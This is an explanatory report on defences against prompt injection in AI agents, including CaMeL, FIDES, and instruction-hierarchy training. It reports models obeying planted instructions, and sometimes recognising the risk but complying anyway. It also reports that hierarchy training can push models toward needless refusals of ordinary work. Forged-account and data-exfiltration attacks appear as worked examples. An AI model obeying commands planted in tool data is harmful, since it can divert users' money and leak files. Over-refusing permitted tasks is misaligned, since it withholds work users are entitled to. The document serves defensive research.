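AEGIS, a design Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, works without help from the provider. It puts the part of the router that handles plain text inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner can't read or change. The rest of the router stays outside, where the operator can still check customers' keys, choose accounts and send bills.

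An enclave is useful to Dana's firm only if it runs the right program. The hardware therefore hashes the program it has loaded and signs a statement containing the hash. Software on the firm's side sends the request only if that hash matches the expected one. The program in the enclave passes the text on unchanged and can send it only to hard-coded destinations.

Unlike AEX, this also protects privacy. The operator no longer sees the request or the reply, so it can't collect passwords from them. It still sees their length and timing, the token count, and which provider account handled the request.

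In tests, all four attack types that Liu and colleagues described succeeded against an ordinary router. AEGIS blocked all four and added about six milliseconds per request. The client has to trust 851 lines of code, few enough for someone to read. In a small trial, two coding agents looked for ten faults that the researchers had planted in that code. One found eight and the other found all ten.

The hardware's statement identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe, so somebody still has to review those 851 lines. Xie and colleagues also assume that the provider is honest and exclude physical attacks on the processor. A sealed router of this kind can't do the financial firm's redaction, because it guarantees that it changes nothing. The provider also signs nothing, so an investigator couldn't use its signature to show what the model wrote.

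A dishonest operator won't install AEGIS, but customers can insist on it if enough honest operators offer it. The evidence for AEGIS so far comes from the researchers' own implementation, which they tested with real providers.

### Prompts signed at their origin

AEX and AEGIS protect text on its way between the client and the provider. In February 2026, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, proposed signing prompts where they start. Each signed prompt P has this form:

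P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

The agent signs the other fields with its own secret key to create the signature σ. When Dana asks the agent to pay the printer invoice, her request becomes the root prompt. If the agent then generates a prompt to search her mail, the new prompt includes the text and signature of both its parent and the root. An investigator could trace the search back to Dana's request.

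The policy lists what the agent may and may not use. A new prompt can be used only for things that its parent, the tool and the organisation all permit. If any of them forbids access to the salary files, every later prompt in the chain inherits that ban, and no wording in a stranger's email can lift it.

This limit is useful, but the agent's key signs Dana's request, the prompts that follow, and any line her grammar extension has added. The agent's signature is weaker evidence than a signed approval from Dana. The inherited policy also wouldn't catch a wrong account number if the agent is allowed to make payments.

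The design also doesn't protect against a router that changes tool calls, because Rajagopalan and Rao assume that the model's output arrives unmodified. A signature would reveal text changed on the way to the model only if something near the model checked the signature.

They report that the system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. The paper gives one representative attack for each category and leaves the full evaluation to later appendices, so the perfect score is hard to assess. They built the system on the platform of Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security, and report no use elsewhere. They acknowledge that the biggest limitation is still the difficulty of writing good policies.

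| Design | What it protects | Who has to take part | Measured cost | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | The link between a request and its reply, including declared changes | Provider, client and any intermediary that rewrites | 0.5–1.5 ms to check a reply | Prototype with a simulated provider |
| Signed actions | The part of a reply that causes an action | Provider and client | About 3 ms per call | Tests on the researchers' gateway |
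| AEGIS | Privacy and accuracy of text passing through the router | Router operator and client | About 6 ms per request | Research implementation tested with real providers |
| Signed prompts | The ancestry of a prompt and the limits it inherits | The agent's developer and the software that controls its tools | 1.8%, full evaluation deferred | Built on the first author's company platform |

The overheads were measured in different tests, so they can't be ranked, but none looks large enough to prevent a design's adoption. Getting several companies to support the same design is probably a bigger obstacle.

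In the meantime, Dana's firm could send requests directly to the provider when they may lead to payments, and keep using the router for work such as drafting letters. The payment requests would no longer switch automatically to another model when the provider is down, so some payments would be late, but a late payment on a 412-euro invoice is easier to put right than one sent to the wrong account.

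## Whether a model can tell who wrote the text it reads

If Dana's firm sends its payment requests straight to the provider, no router can rewrite them, and the stranger's email reaches the model under a correct tool tag. The firm then depends on the model to treat that email as information rather than instructions. Developers train models to do this, and the training helps. But in experiments on open models, how a text sounded often influenced the models more than the tag around it did.

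### Training models to rank their sources

Researchers call the ranking of system, user and tool text the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in a 2024 paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which ranked system messages first, user messages second and tool results last. OpenAI later added a developer level just below the system level, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge*.

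Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, state the rule in terms of sets. B₀ contains every possible reply. Going down the ranking, the instructions of each role i allow a set of replies Cᵢ:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if no reply is in both

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only when the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. The developer of Dana's agent requires it to ask before any payment above 1,000 euros. If an email demands immediate payment of 5,000 euros, the agent can't follow both instructions and should ignore the email. But an email telling the agent to use a new account number for Hallam Print conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction, because Dana didn't name an account. Under this rule alone, the agent would use the new number. Even under the Model Spec's stricter rule for tool results, the agent has to take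 an account number from somebody's email.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on the hierarchy using easy tasks, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure would usually mean the model had obeyed the wrong message. A second model wrote the conflicting lower-ranked message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program then checked whether the reply followed the higher-ranked rule, and the training rewarded replies that did.

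The average share of replies that followed the rule rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, which includes attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, resistance rose from 44% to 100%. The training tasks are not much like those attacks, so memorisation alone can't explain the improvement.

Guo and colleagues paid 127 testers to keep refining their attacks, with a bounty for success. The testers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and still succeeded in 11.7% against the retrained one. When the same model also checked each reply for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. The researchers also trained another model to attack the retrained one, and its success rate kept rising as it trained.

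Training harder on conflicts can also make a model less helpful. When the researchers left out the tasks that penalise needless refusals, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A model can score well on following the hierarchy partly by refusing things it should do, and Dana would soon stop using an agent that refused to pay ordinary invoices.

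Other groups have changed what the model learns to do when instructions conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains the model to reason about how the instructions relate before it starts the task. *HIPO* (2026) treats compliance with the system prompt as a constraint and maximizes usefulness to the user within it. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) has the model apply the higher-ranked instruction to the whole lower-ranked message, including any commands in it, much as a program applies a function to its input.

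*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which form ten pairs that could conflict. The extra levels would let a developer rank Dana's saved settings separately from her messages. But all data and tool outputs share the bottom level, so Hallam Print's invoice and the stranger's email would still have the same rank.

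### Reading roles from inside the model

These tests measure only what a model does. A model that obeys a planted instruction may have mistaken its source, or may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examines the model's internal state to try to distinguish these two cases.

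As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. Real conversations would be poor training data for a probe of roles, because text in user tags also tends to sound like a user, and the probe could learn to detect either the tags or the writing style.

Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped identical copies of each passage in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. They controlled for the words' position in the context and excluded the tags' own tokens from the training data, so the probe could learn only how a tag changes the hidden states of the words inside it.

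For each token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe gives a probability for every role. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness":

Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

They define "CoTness" the same way for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

They first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. When they removed all the tags, it was still 83% (the paper's appendix gives 82%). When they put the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning's CoTness was 85% again and its Userness was only 2%. This last result is the most informative because the tags and the style indicated different roles, and the probe's reading matched the style.

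Because one conversation could be a fluke, they repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models. They put real users' messages under tool tags, creating the mismatch an agent faces when a web page contains a command.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Probability of the tool role under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
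| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points. Userness would have dropped to about zero if the tag alone had determined it.

For system text, position seems to matter more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, that prompt registered as system text with a probability of about 5%, while untagged text at the beginning came close to 100%. A payment limit near the end of a long system prompt might therefore register only weakly as a system instruction, at least in this model.

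### Userness and successful attacks

A strange measurement inside a model matters to Dana's firm only if it goes with bad actions. To test whether it does, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which an agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. They varied only the text around the command, using 212 versions, some of which claimed that the command came from a particular source. They measured the command's Userness before the model wrote anything.

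The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, with the rate rising almost steadily in between. Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. The claimed source doesn't explain the whole pattern. After controlling for it, the paper's regression implies that a 10-percentage-point increase in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

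Ye and colleagues also designed an attack that exploits this confusion, and it succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models that had resisted nearly all standard attacks.

### Does the confusion cause the attack?

Userness predicted which attacks would work, but that alone doesn't show that role confusion made them work. One of the paper's authors, who posts online as charlescye, gives a fuller causal argument. Changing the text around the command changes the confusion while the command stays fixed. The attack succeeds after userness is measured, so its success can't have caused the measurement. And any third factor that caused both the confusion and the success, he argues, would have to be role identity itself or a component of it.

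The last step is the weakest. Dana might know that an email came from a stranger and still believe that it quotes her manager. Similarly, a model might classify a page as tool output and still treat one of its sentences as the user's because the page attributes it to the user. That attribution could then raise both Userness and obedience without Userness causing the obedience.

A more direct test is steering, in which researchers change the model's hidden states and see whether its behaviour changes. charlescye says the team's early steering results looked good but turned out not to be robust. He describes the directions the probes find as downstream measurements of the model's role feature, not the feature that drives behaviour. So the probe may help flag a risky page, but a developer can't assume that changing what the probe measures would make the model safe.

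There is also evidence that models can recognise an attack and still go along with it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A probe correctly flagged a planted instruction in 634 turns, and in 47% of those the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Ye and colleagues describe the failure as one of perception. That seems too strong as a general account, although recognising a risk isn't quite the same as recognising who wrote the text.

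### How far the result extends

The 1,000 trials used only gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack. In an earlier comparison in the same paper, standard prompt injections succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time against the other models. The rise from 2% to 70% may be quite different in a model that rarely obeys injected commands.

Access also limited which models the researchers could probe. A probe needs a model's hidden states, which outsiders can get only from open models, and the four they probed have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training. Closed models may have improved without getting better at registering sources. In Anthropic's test, attacks on Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards succeeded 3.8% of the time. That is far below 70%, but the tests differ, and the figure doesn't show whether the model registers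 sources better or just recognises more attacks. charlescye suspects, based on anecdotes, that heavy training against attacks makes models trust their own reasoning less and give less weight to roles in general.

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts, and scored each method on how reliably it ranked attacks above harmless texts (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They set the role probe to measure how much the text registered as system text. It scored 0.82 for Qwen and 0.80 for Gemma on attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 on attacks that failed. The link between role confusion and success, which the original paper measured only in gpt-oss-20b, seems to hold in at least two other models, though the gap was small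 for Gemma.

Another method did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. It measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, which is closer to measuring what influences the reply. PIShield, which is trained to detect whether an injection is present, did better on failed attacks than on successful ones. A firm that tests a detector on a mix of successful and failed attacks could end up with one that is weakest on the attacks that do damage.

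### Marking instructions and data in the architecture

Instead of hoping that a model learns to respect tags, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, build the distinction into the model's input. A model starts by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "pay" normally gets the same embedding whether Dana or a stranger wrote it, and the model has to work out the difference from the surrounding text. ASIDE uses two versions:

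embedding of an instruction token = E

embedding of a data token = R(E)

R is a fixed 90-degree rotation. It splits the list into pairs and turns each pair (x, y) into (−y, x). If the embedding of "pay" began with 0.3 and 0.8, its data version would begin with −0.8 and 0.3. The application's software determines which version the model receives, so no wording in an email can change it.

Zverev and colleagues added ASIDE to six open models and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary examples that included no attacks. Compared with the same models fine-tuned in the usual way, with markers around instructions and data, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of planted instructions and from 45% to 36% on another. Usefulness stayed about the same. The gains were uneven, and Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE on the second set.

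An earlier method, ISE, adds a learned offset to data embeddings, but it barely changed the average attack rates. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer with either method, but with ISE the advantage had mostly disappeared by the later layers. This suggests that marking data at the input helps only if the later layers preserve the mark.

In a causal test, the researchers also gave the planted instruction in an ASIDE model's input the embeddings used for instructions instead of those used for data, without changing any words. The model then carried out the planted instruction almost twice as often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with a probe, because the researchers changed the mark themselves. The test shows that an internal mark can affect behaviour in a model built to use one, but it doesn't show that a missing mark explains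 every prompt injection in ordinary models.

In the same study, ordinary models also separated instructions from data after several layers, though less cleanly. This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' claim that the boundary doesn't exist inside the model. But the two teams used different models and trained their probes on different text, so their results aren't directly comparable. An ordinary model may well contain some usable information about the source and still fail to act on it.

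Zverev and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on single exchanges and left longer conversations to later work. Dana's agent searches, reads and calls tools over many steps, and writes notes that mix her words with other people's. Somebody would have to decide whether each note counts as an instruction or as data.

### What a correct label can and can't do

ASIDE also depends on the application to label the text correctly. Dana's grammar extension added its line inside her message, so the line's tokens would get instruction embeddings, and the model would have more reason than before to follow it. Labelling mistakes by the application therefore do more harm when the model separates instructions from data more strongly.

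Even with perfect labels and a model that always respected them, the agent could still pay the wrong account. The stranger can redirect the payment with a plausible sentence about a change of bank details, without giving the agent an order. Neither a tool tag nor a rotated embedding shows who sent an email or whether the sender is authorized to provide Hallam Print's bank details.

If a log shows the stranger's email under a tool tag, an investigator has good evidence that the application labelled it correctly, but not that the model treated it as information. In the probe tests, user-style text kept at least 75% Userness under the same kind of tag. Before releasing the money, the firm therefore needs a check that uses the label without relying on the model to follow it.

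## Tracking the source of data outside the model: CaMeL and FIDES

Dana's firm needs a check that still works when the model misreads an email. Information-flow control puts that check in ordinary software, which labels each value with its source, carries the labels along whenever the agent copies or combines values, and compares them with a rule before allowing an action. Computer scientists have studied the idea since the 1970s. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and FIDES, from Microsoft, applied it to AI agents in 2025. Both block nearly every attack in the field's usual test, but in most published runs they finish only about half of the ordinary tasks.

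### How labels combine

A source label lists where a value came from. When software computes something from two values, x and y, the result gets both lists:

sources(f(x, y)) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

Here f can be any operation, from adding two numbers to having a model summarise two emails. If the agent converts Hallam Print's 412 euros into dollars, the dollar amount has two sources, the supplier's email and the currency converter.

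Many rules only need to know whether a value is trusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced FIDES, write T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for the label of a mixture:

T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U

One untrusted ingredient is enough to make the result untrusted. Labels can also list who may read a value, and in that case mixing shortens the list:

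readers(f(x, y)) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without any attacker. Priya emails Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, emails Alex to ask about them. An agent reads both messages and drafts a reply to Marco. Only Alex was allowed to read both emails, so only Alex may read the draft, and the agent has to ask before sending it.

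The rules become imprecise when f is a language model. Its reply may depend on any word in its context, and the software can't determine which words affected it, so the safe choice is to give the reply the labels of everything in the context, as MemLineage does in its simplest setting.

### CaMeL: the program comes before the email

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The division between the models follows a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison.

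1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen any emails, web pages or other tool results.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable, with labels for the value's sources and permitted readers.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, it calls a quarantined model. This model can read untrusted text but has no tools, and it returns a value that the interpreter labels and stores.
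4. Before a tool call goes ahead, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or denies the call.

In Dana's case, suppose the firm now keeps a ledger of approved suppliers and their account numbers. The privileged model could turn her request into this invented program:

```
supplier = find_in_ledger("printer supplier")
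emails = search_mail(supplier.name + " March invoice")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Amount due?", emails, number)
send_money(to=supplier.account, amount=amount)
```

The interpreter would attach these labels:

| Value | Sources | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name and account number | Dana's request, ledger | Yes |
| Emails found | Dana's request, ledger, the emails' senders | No |
| Amount, 412 euros | Dana's request, ledger, the emails' senders, quarantined model | No |

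Suppose the firm's policy requires the account number to come from the user or the ledger, and allows an amount to come from an email only if it is no more than 1,000 euros. The payment meets both conditions and goes through.

If the search also finds the stranger's email, the quarantined model will read the forged account number in it. The forged number has no effect because the program takes the account number from the ledger. An order in the email to forward the firm's mail also fails because the program has no forwarding step. Untrusted data can't add a branch to the program, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it can still affect which existing branch runs.

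The stranger could have more success by lying about the amount. If the email claims that Hallam Print is owed 940 euros and the quarantined model believes it, the firm overpays its own supplier by 528 euros, even though every label is correct and the policy has worked as written. A label only records where a number came from, so the firm needs another check, such as matching the invoice against a purchase order, to confirm that the number is right. Likewise, if a colleague copies the forged account number into the ledger, the next payment will go to the stranger because the number is now labeled as trusted.

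CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so neither protects Dana against her browser extension, a poisoned tool description or a dishonest router.

### Someone has to write the policies

The 1,000-euro policy is a business decision, and a different firm might reasonably choose another. Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter payment rule as an example:

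AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point, on every path the program could take", and "tainted" means that a value isn't known to be trustworthy. So the agent may never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from a doubtful source. This rule would have stopped the overpayment, but also the correct payment, because Dana's 412 euros also comes from an email.

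Somebody has to make such choices for every tool that can do harm. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 CaMeL policies for just four simulated workplaces. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments with no policies, partly because any set they picked would have been arbitrary. That is fair for an experiment, but a firm has to choose a set of policies.

CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, which makes it awkward to require, for instance, that a manager approve a transfer before it happens. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it sends the privileged model a description of that path and a request for a corrected program. It could check 22 of the 28 policies in advance. The rest depend on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a file at that moment.

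In a separate test, CaMeLoT rejected all seven programs that the researchers deliberately made unsafe, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The result shows what checking in advance adds, but it doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails, because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL's policies can't easily express.

### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

A program written in advance can't adapt much to unexpected results. FIDES instead keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model called the planner chooses a tool, receives the result and chooses again.

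The planner's context also has a label, which creates a problem. If the planner reads one email from outside the firm, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and a policy that allows payments only when the decision is trusted will block payments for the rest of the run. Labels can spread this way until the agent is allowed to do almost nothing.

FIDES therefore hides any tool result that would make the context less trusted. It stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see an email's date but not its subject or body. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it and put the answer into a new variable. The planner can also read the variable itself, but the context then takes on the label of the variable's contents.

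Costa and colleagues add a compromise for cases where the planner needs information about the hidden text to choose its next step. The planner queries the quarantined model, which must give a restricted answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The software enforces this format and includes it in the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, and a choice from eight options at most three, which is too little for a sentence telling the planner what to do.

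The planner could handle Dana's request without ever reading the stranger's text. It could ask whether the emails include a March invoice from Hallam Print. If they do, it has the amount extracted into a variable and passes that variable to the payment tool, along with the account number from the ledger.

Even a one-bit answer can lose the firm money. If the planner checks whether the supplier has cancelled the invoice, an incorrect answer determines whether 412 euros leaves the account. Restricting the answer limits an attacker to the options on the list, so the firm has to be able to tolerate the wrong option being chosen.

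### Results on AgentDojo

Most groups test these designs on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. The attack tests plant instructions in the data the agent will read. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

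Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o. They also tested an ordinary agent with the same kind of labels and policies but no way to hide text. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last row is a simple average of the four settings.

| Setting | No defence | Labels and policies only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
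| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The banking and Slack rows show how much spreading labels can reduce task completion. Hiding text recovered some of that loss. In travel, hiding text lowered completion, because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

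When the researchers attacked the undefended agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding text without enforcing policies reduced that to 21, and adding the policies reduced it to zero.

The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES should be read with caution. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real firm can't label its data this way because it doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The researchers also reviewed by hand the three attacks that AgentDojo's software had scored as successful against FIDES, and concluded that none was. One reason they give for such corrections is that some attacks changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. This is consistent with FIDES's guarantees, but a user who acts on the altered answer could still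 lose money.

Tests by other groups agree that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but differ on how much it reduces performance on ordinary tasks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". Later tests found larger losses. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian found that CaMeL with GPT-4o cut attack success from 40% to zero, but also cut task completion from 79% to 53%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The two 2026 papers each present a competing system, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

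Nikolaou and colleagues, who build on CaMeL, had more reason to set it up well. In their run with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 tasks even though there was no attack. Another 22 failed with both systems because the program didn't do what the user had asked. A better model could fix many of those 22 failures, but the 17 blocked tasks would probably need different policies.

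CaMeL is also slow. Wang and colleagues found that tasks took an average of 49 seconds with CaMeL, against about 5 without a defence, and used about seven times as many tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) puts the increase at only 2.8 times for input tokens and 2.7 times for output tokens, probably in part because it reports the median task and leaves out the text of the tool descriptions. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and making extra calls to the quarantined model. Taking 49 seconds hardly matters for an invoice, but it would matter to someone waiting for an answer in a chat window.

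Costa and colleagues report no measurements of FIDES's overhead and say they didn't optimise it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compared designs based on CaMeL and FIDES on a different kind of task, in which agents operate a computer screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times. The FIDES version sent the planner its full history at every step, while the CaMeL version planned once.

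Most of these figures come from models that were already old in 2026. Newer ones write better programs and handle variables more reliably, so completion rates should be higher now. They also resist more attacks on their own, so the defence adds less than it did for GPT-4o. There is still a good argument for a fixed rule for payments, because the firm can read it and know what it forbids.

### When the user wants the document obeyed

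Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a document. Dana might ask the agent to pay everything on a list a colleague has emailed her. The list then determines whom the agent pays and how many payments it makes, which is the kind of influence that information-flow control is meant to prevent.

Such tasks are common in AgentDojo's banking setting, where many ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues regard FIDES's failure on these as intended behaviour. By their count, 44% of the banking tasks and 5% of the office tasks require a sequence of steps that depends on what the data contain. FIDES's restricted answers might help with some of them, but they left that feature out of the AgentDojo tests.

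Wang and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, while an undefended agent with GPT-4o completed 53%. Although the test comes from a competitor, the result suggests that CaMeL suits routine jobs whose steps someone could write down beforehand.

The other option is to let somebody raise the trust level of a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) makes this an explicit step in the agent's program, called "endorse", which a reviewer can find and question later. In Dana's case, she should probably give the endorsement herself, after the software has shown her each payee and amount. If she endorses the list without reading it, whoever wrote it can have payments sent to anyone they choose.

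### Where labels get lost

The guarantee holds only as far as the software tracks labels. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that could expose secrets. A program can reveal information by skipping a step, because an observer may work out why it was skipped, but CaMeL's interpreter updates labels only for the steps it runs. The tracking also doesn't cover an ordinary retry loop around the interpreter. The FIDES paper openly accepts some of this risk. FIDES stops the agent from copying a secret to the wrong place, but someone who can watch the agent's sequence of tool calls may still infer part of the secret.

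Garby and colleagues respond with a small programming language in which every operation carries labels, and with machine-checked proofs that the labels work as intended. In AgentDojo's banking setting, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policies off, and turning those policies on halves CaMeL's completion rate there. The proofs cover how labels travel through a program, but they can't show that the ledger was labelled correctly to begin with.

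Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the firm has three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a mail agent, a payment agent, and a coordinator that passes messages between them. The coordinator writes the mail agent's summary into a request and sends it to the payment agent. The payment agent treats the coordinator as its user, so a sentence from the stranger's email reaches the payment agent's privileged model as a trusted instruction.

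Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with three CaMeL agents that had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Text planted in the database caused the last agent to email the summary to an outsider as well. The researchers also argue mathematically that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately can't be enough once a system has several agents and any tool that returns untrusted data.

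Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the labels travel with the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The improvement from 0.2% to 0.0% is tiny because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploit the gap, and an attacker who knew about it would do better. The fix also lowered task completion, though only modestly for the strongest models.

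### AuthGraph: comparing what happened with what should have happened

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed AuthGraph, which lets the agent read untrusted text but checks its actions just before they take effect. It builds two graphs, or diagrams of linked steps, one showing what the user's request should lead to and the other showing what the agent is doing.

A planner model generates the first graph from only the request and the list of tools. The graph lists the expected tool calls and, for each sensitive input, the tools that may supply the value. A second model generates the second graph from the full record of the run. Planted text may mislead this model, so AuthGraph doesn't rely on it to identify where values came from. AuthGraph searches for the value in the original output of the permitted tool and uses another model only if the search finds nothing.

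In the paper's example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a planted flight code. The first graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search. AuthGraph doesn't find the planted code in the search results, so it blocks the booking, even though the user asked to book a flight.

With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, while task completion fell from 79% to 76%. Tasks took 1.9 times as long and used 4.2 times as many tokens. Removing the check on where values came from raised attack success to 18%. AuthGraph completed 51% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, because its planner can extend the first graph during a run, within a fixed list of tools.

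This is attractive because the firm no longer has to write a policy for every tool. But a model now writes the policy for each request, and it can choose badly. Dana didn't mention the ledger, so the planner model may decide that the supplier's account number should come from the mail search. The stranger's number would then pass, because it did come from the mail search. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AuthGraph can't catch an attacker who has tampered with the permitted source. They also exclude requests to do whatever an email says. And because models make some of the decisions, AuthGraph doesn't offer the strict guarantee that a fixed CaMeL policy does.

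Their account of earlier systems is less reliable than their experiments. They say CaMeL doesn't track where values come from, but its source labels do. They put FIDES's task completion at about 25% but don't report running it themselves, while Costa and colleagues report 41% to 59% across the four settings.

### Labels in products

Microsoft has added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its kit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the addition on 20 May. Developers can switch FIDES on with a few lines of configuration. By default it hides untrusted results from the main model, and it records the labels and policy decisions for each tool call.

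Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories. The labels travel in the protocol's existing metadata fields, so software that doesn't understand them can still use the server. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, can enforce policies based on these labels if the user turns on an experimental setting, but it doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or other MCP servers.

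The server labels everything from a public repository as untrusted and everything from a private one as trusted. This rule is easy to apply and would stop a stranger's comment on a public project from getting private code published. But the label depends only on where text is stored, so text that an employee pasted into a private repository from a stranger's email would be labeled trusted.

For other MCP servers, Microsoft offers an open-source gateway that labels data as it passes through. Someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that determines its labels, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft suggests that hints tool makers already supply, such as "read-only", could reduce this work, though a firm should rely on them only when it already trusts the supplier.

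More worryingly, Agent Framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. They should, at least in any agent that can make payments. If the label were missing from Dana's mail tool, the stranger's account number would get through without a warning. Under the stricter default, the firm would discover the missing label as soon as the agent refused to pay an ordinary invoice.

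## Attribution after the event: which text caused the action

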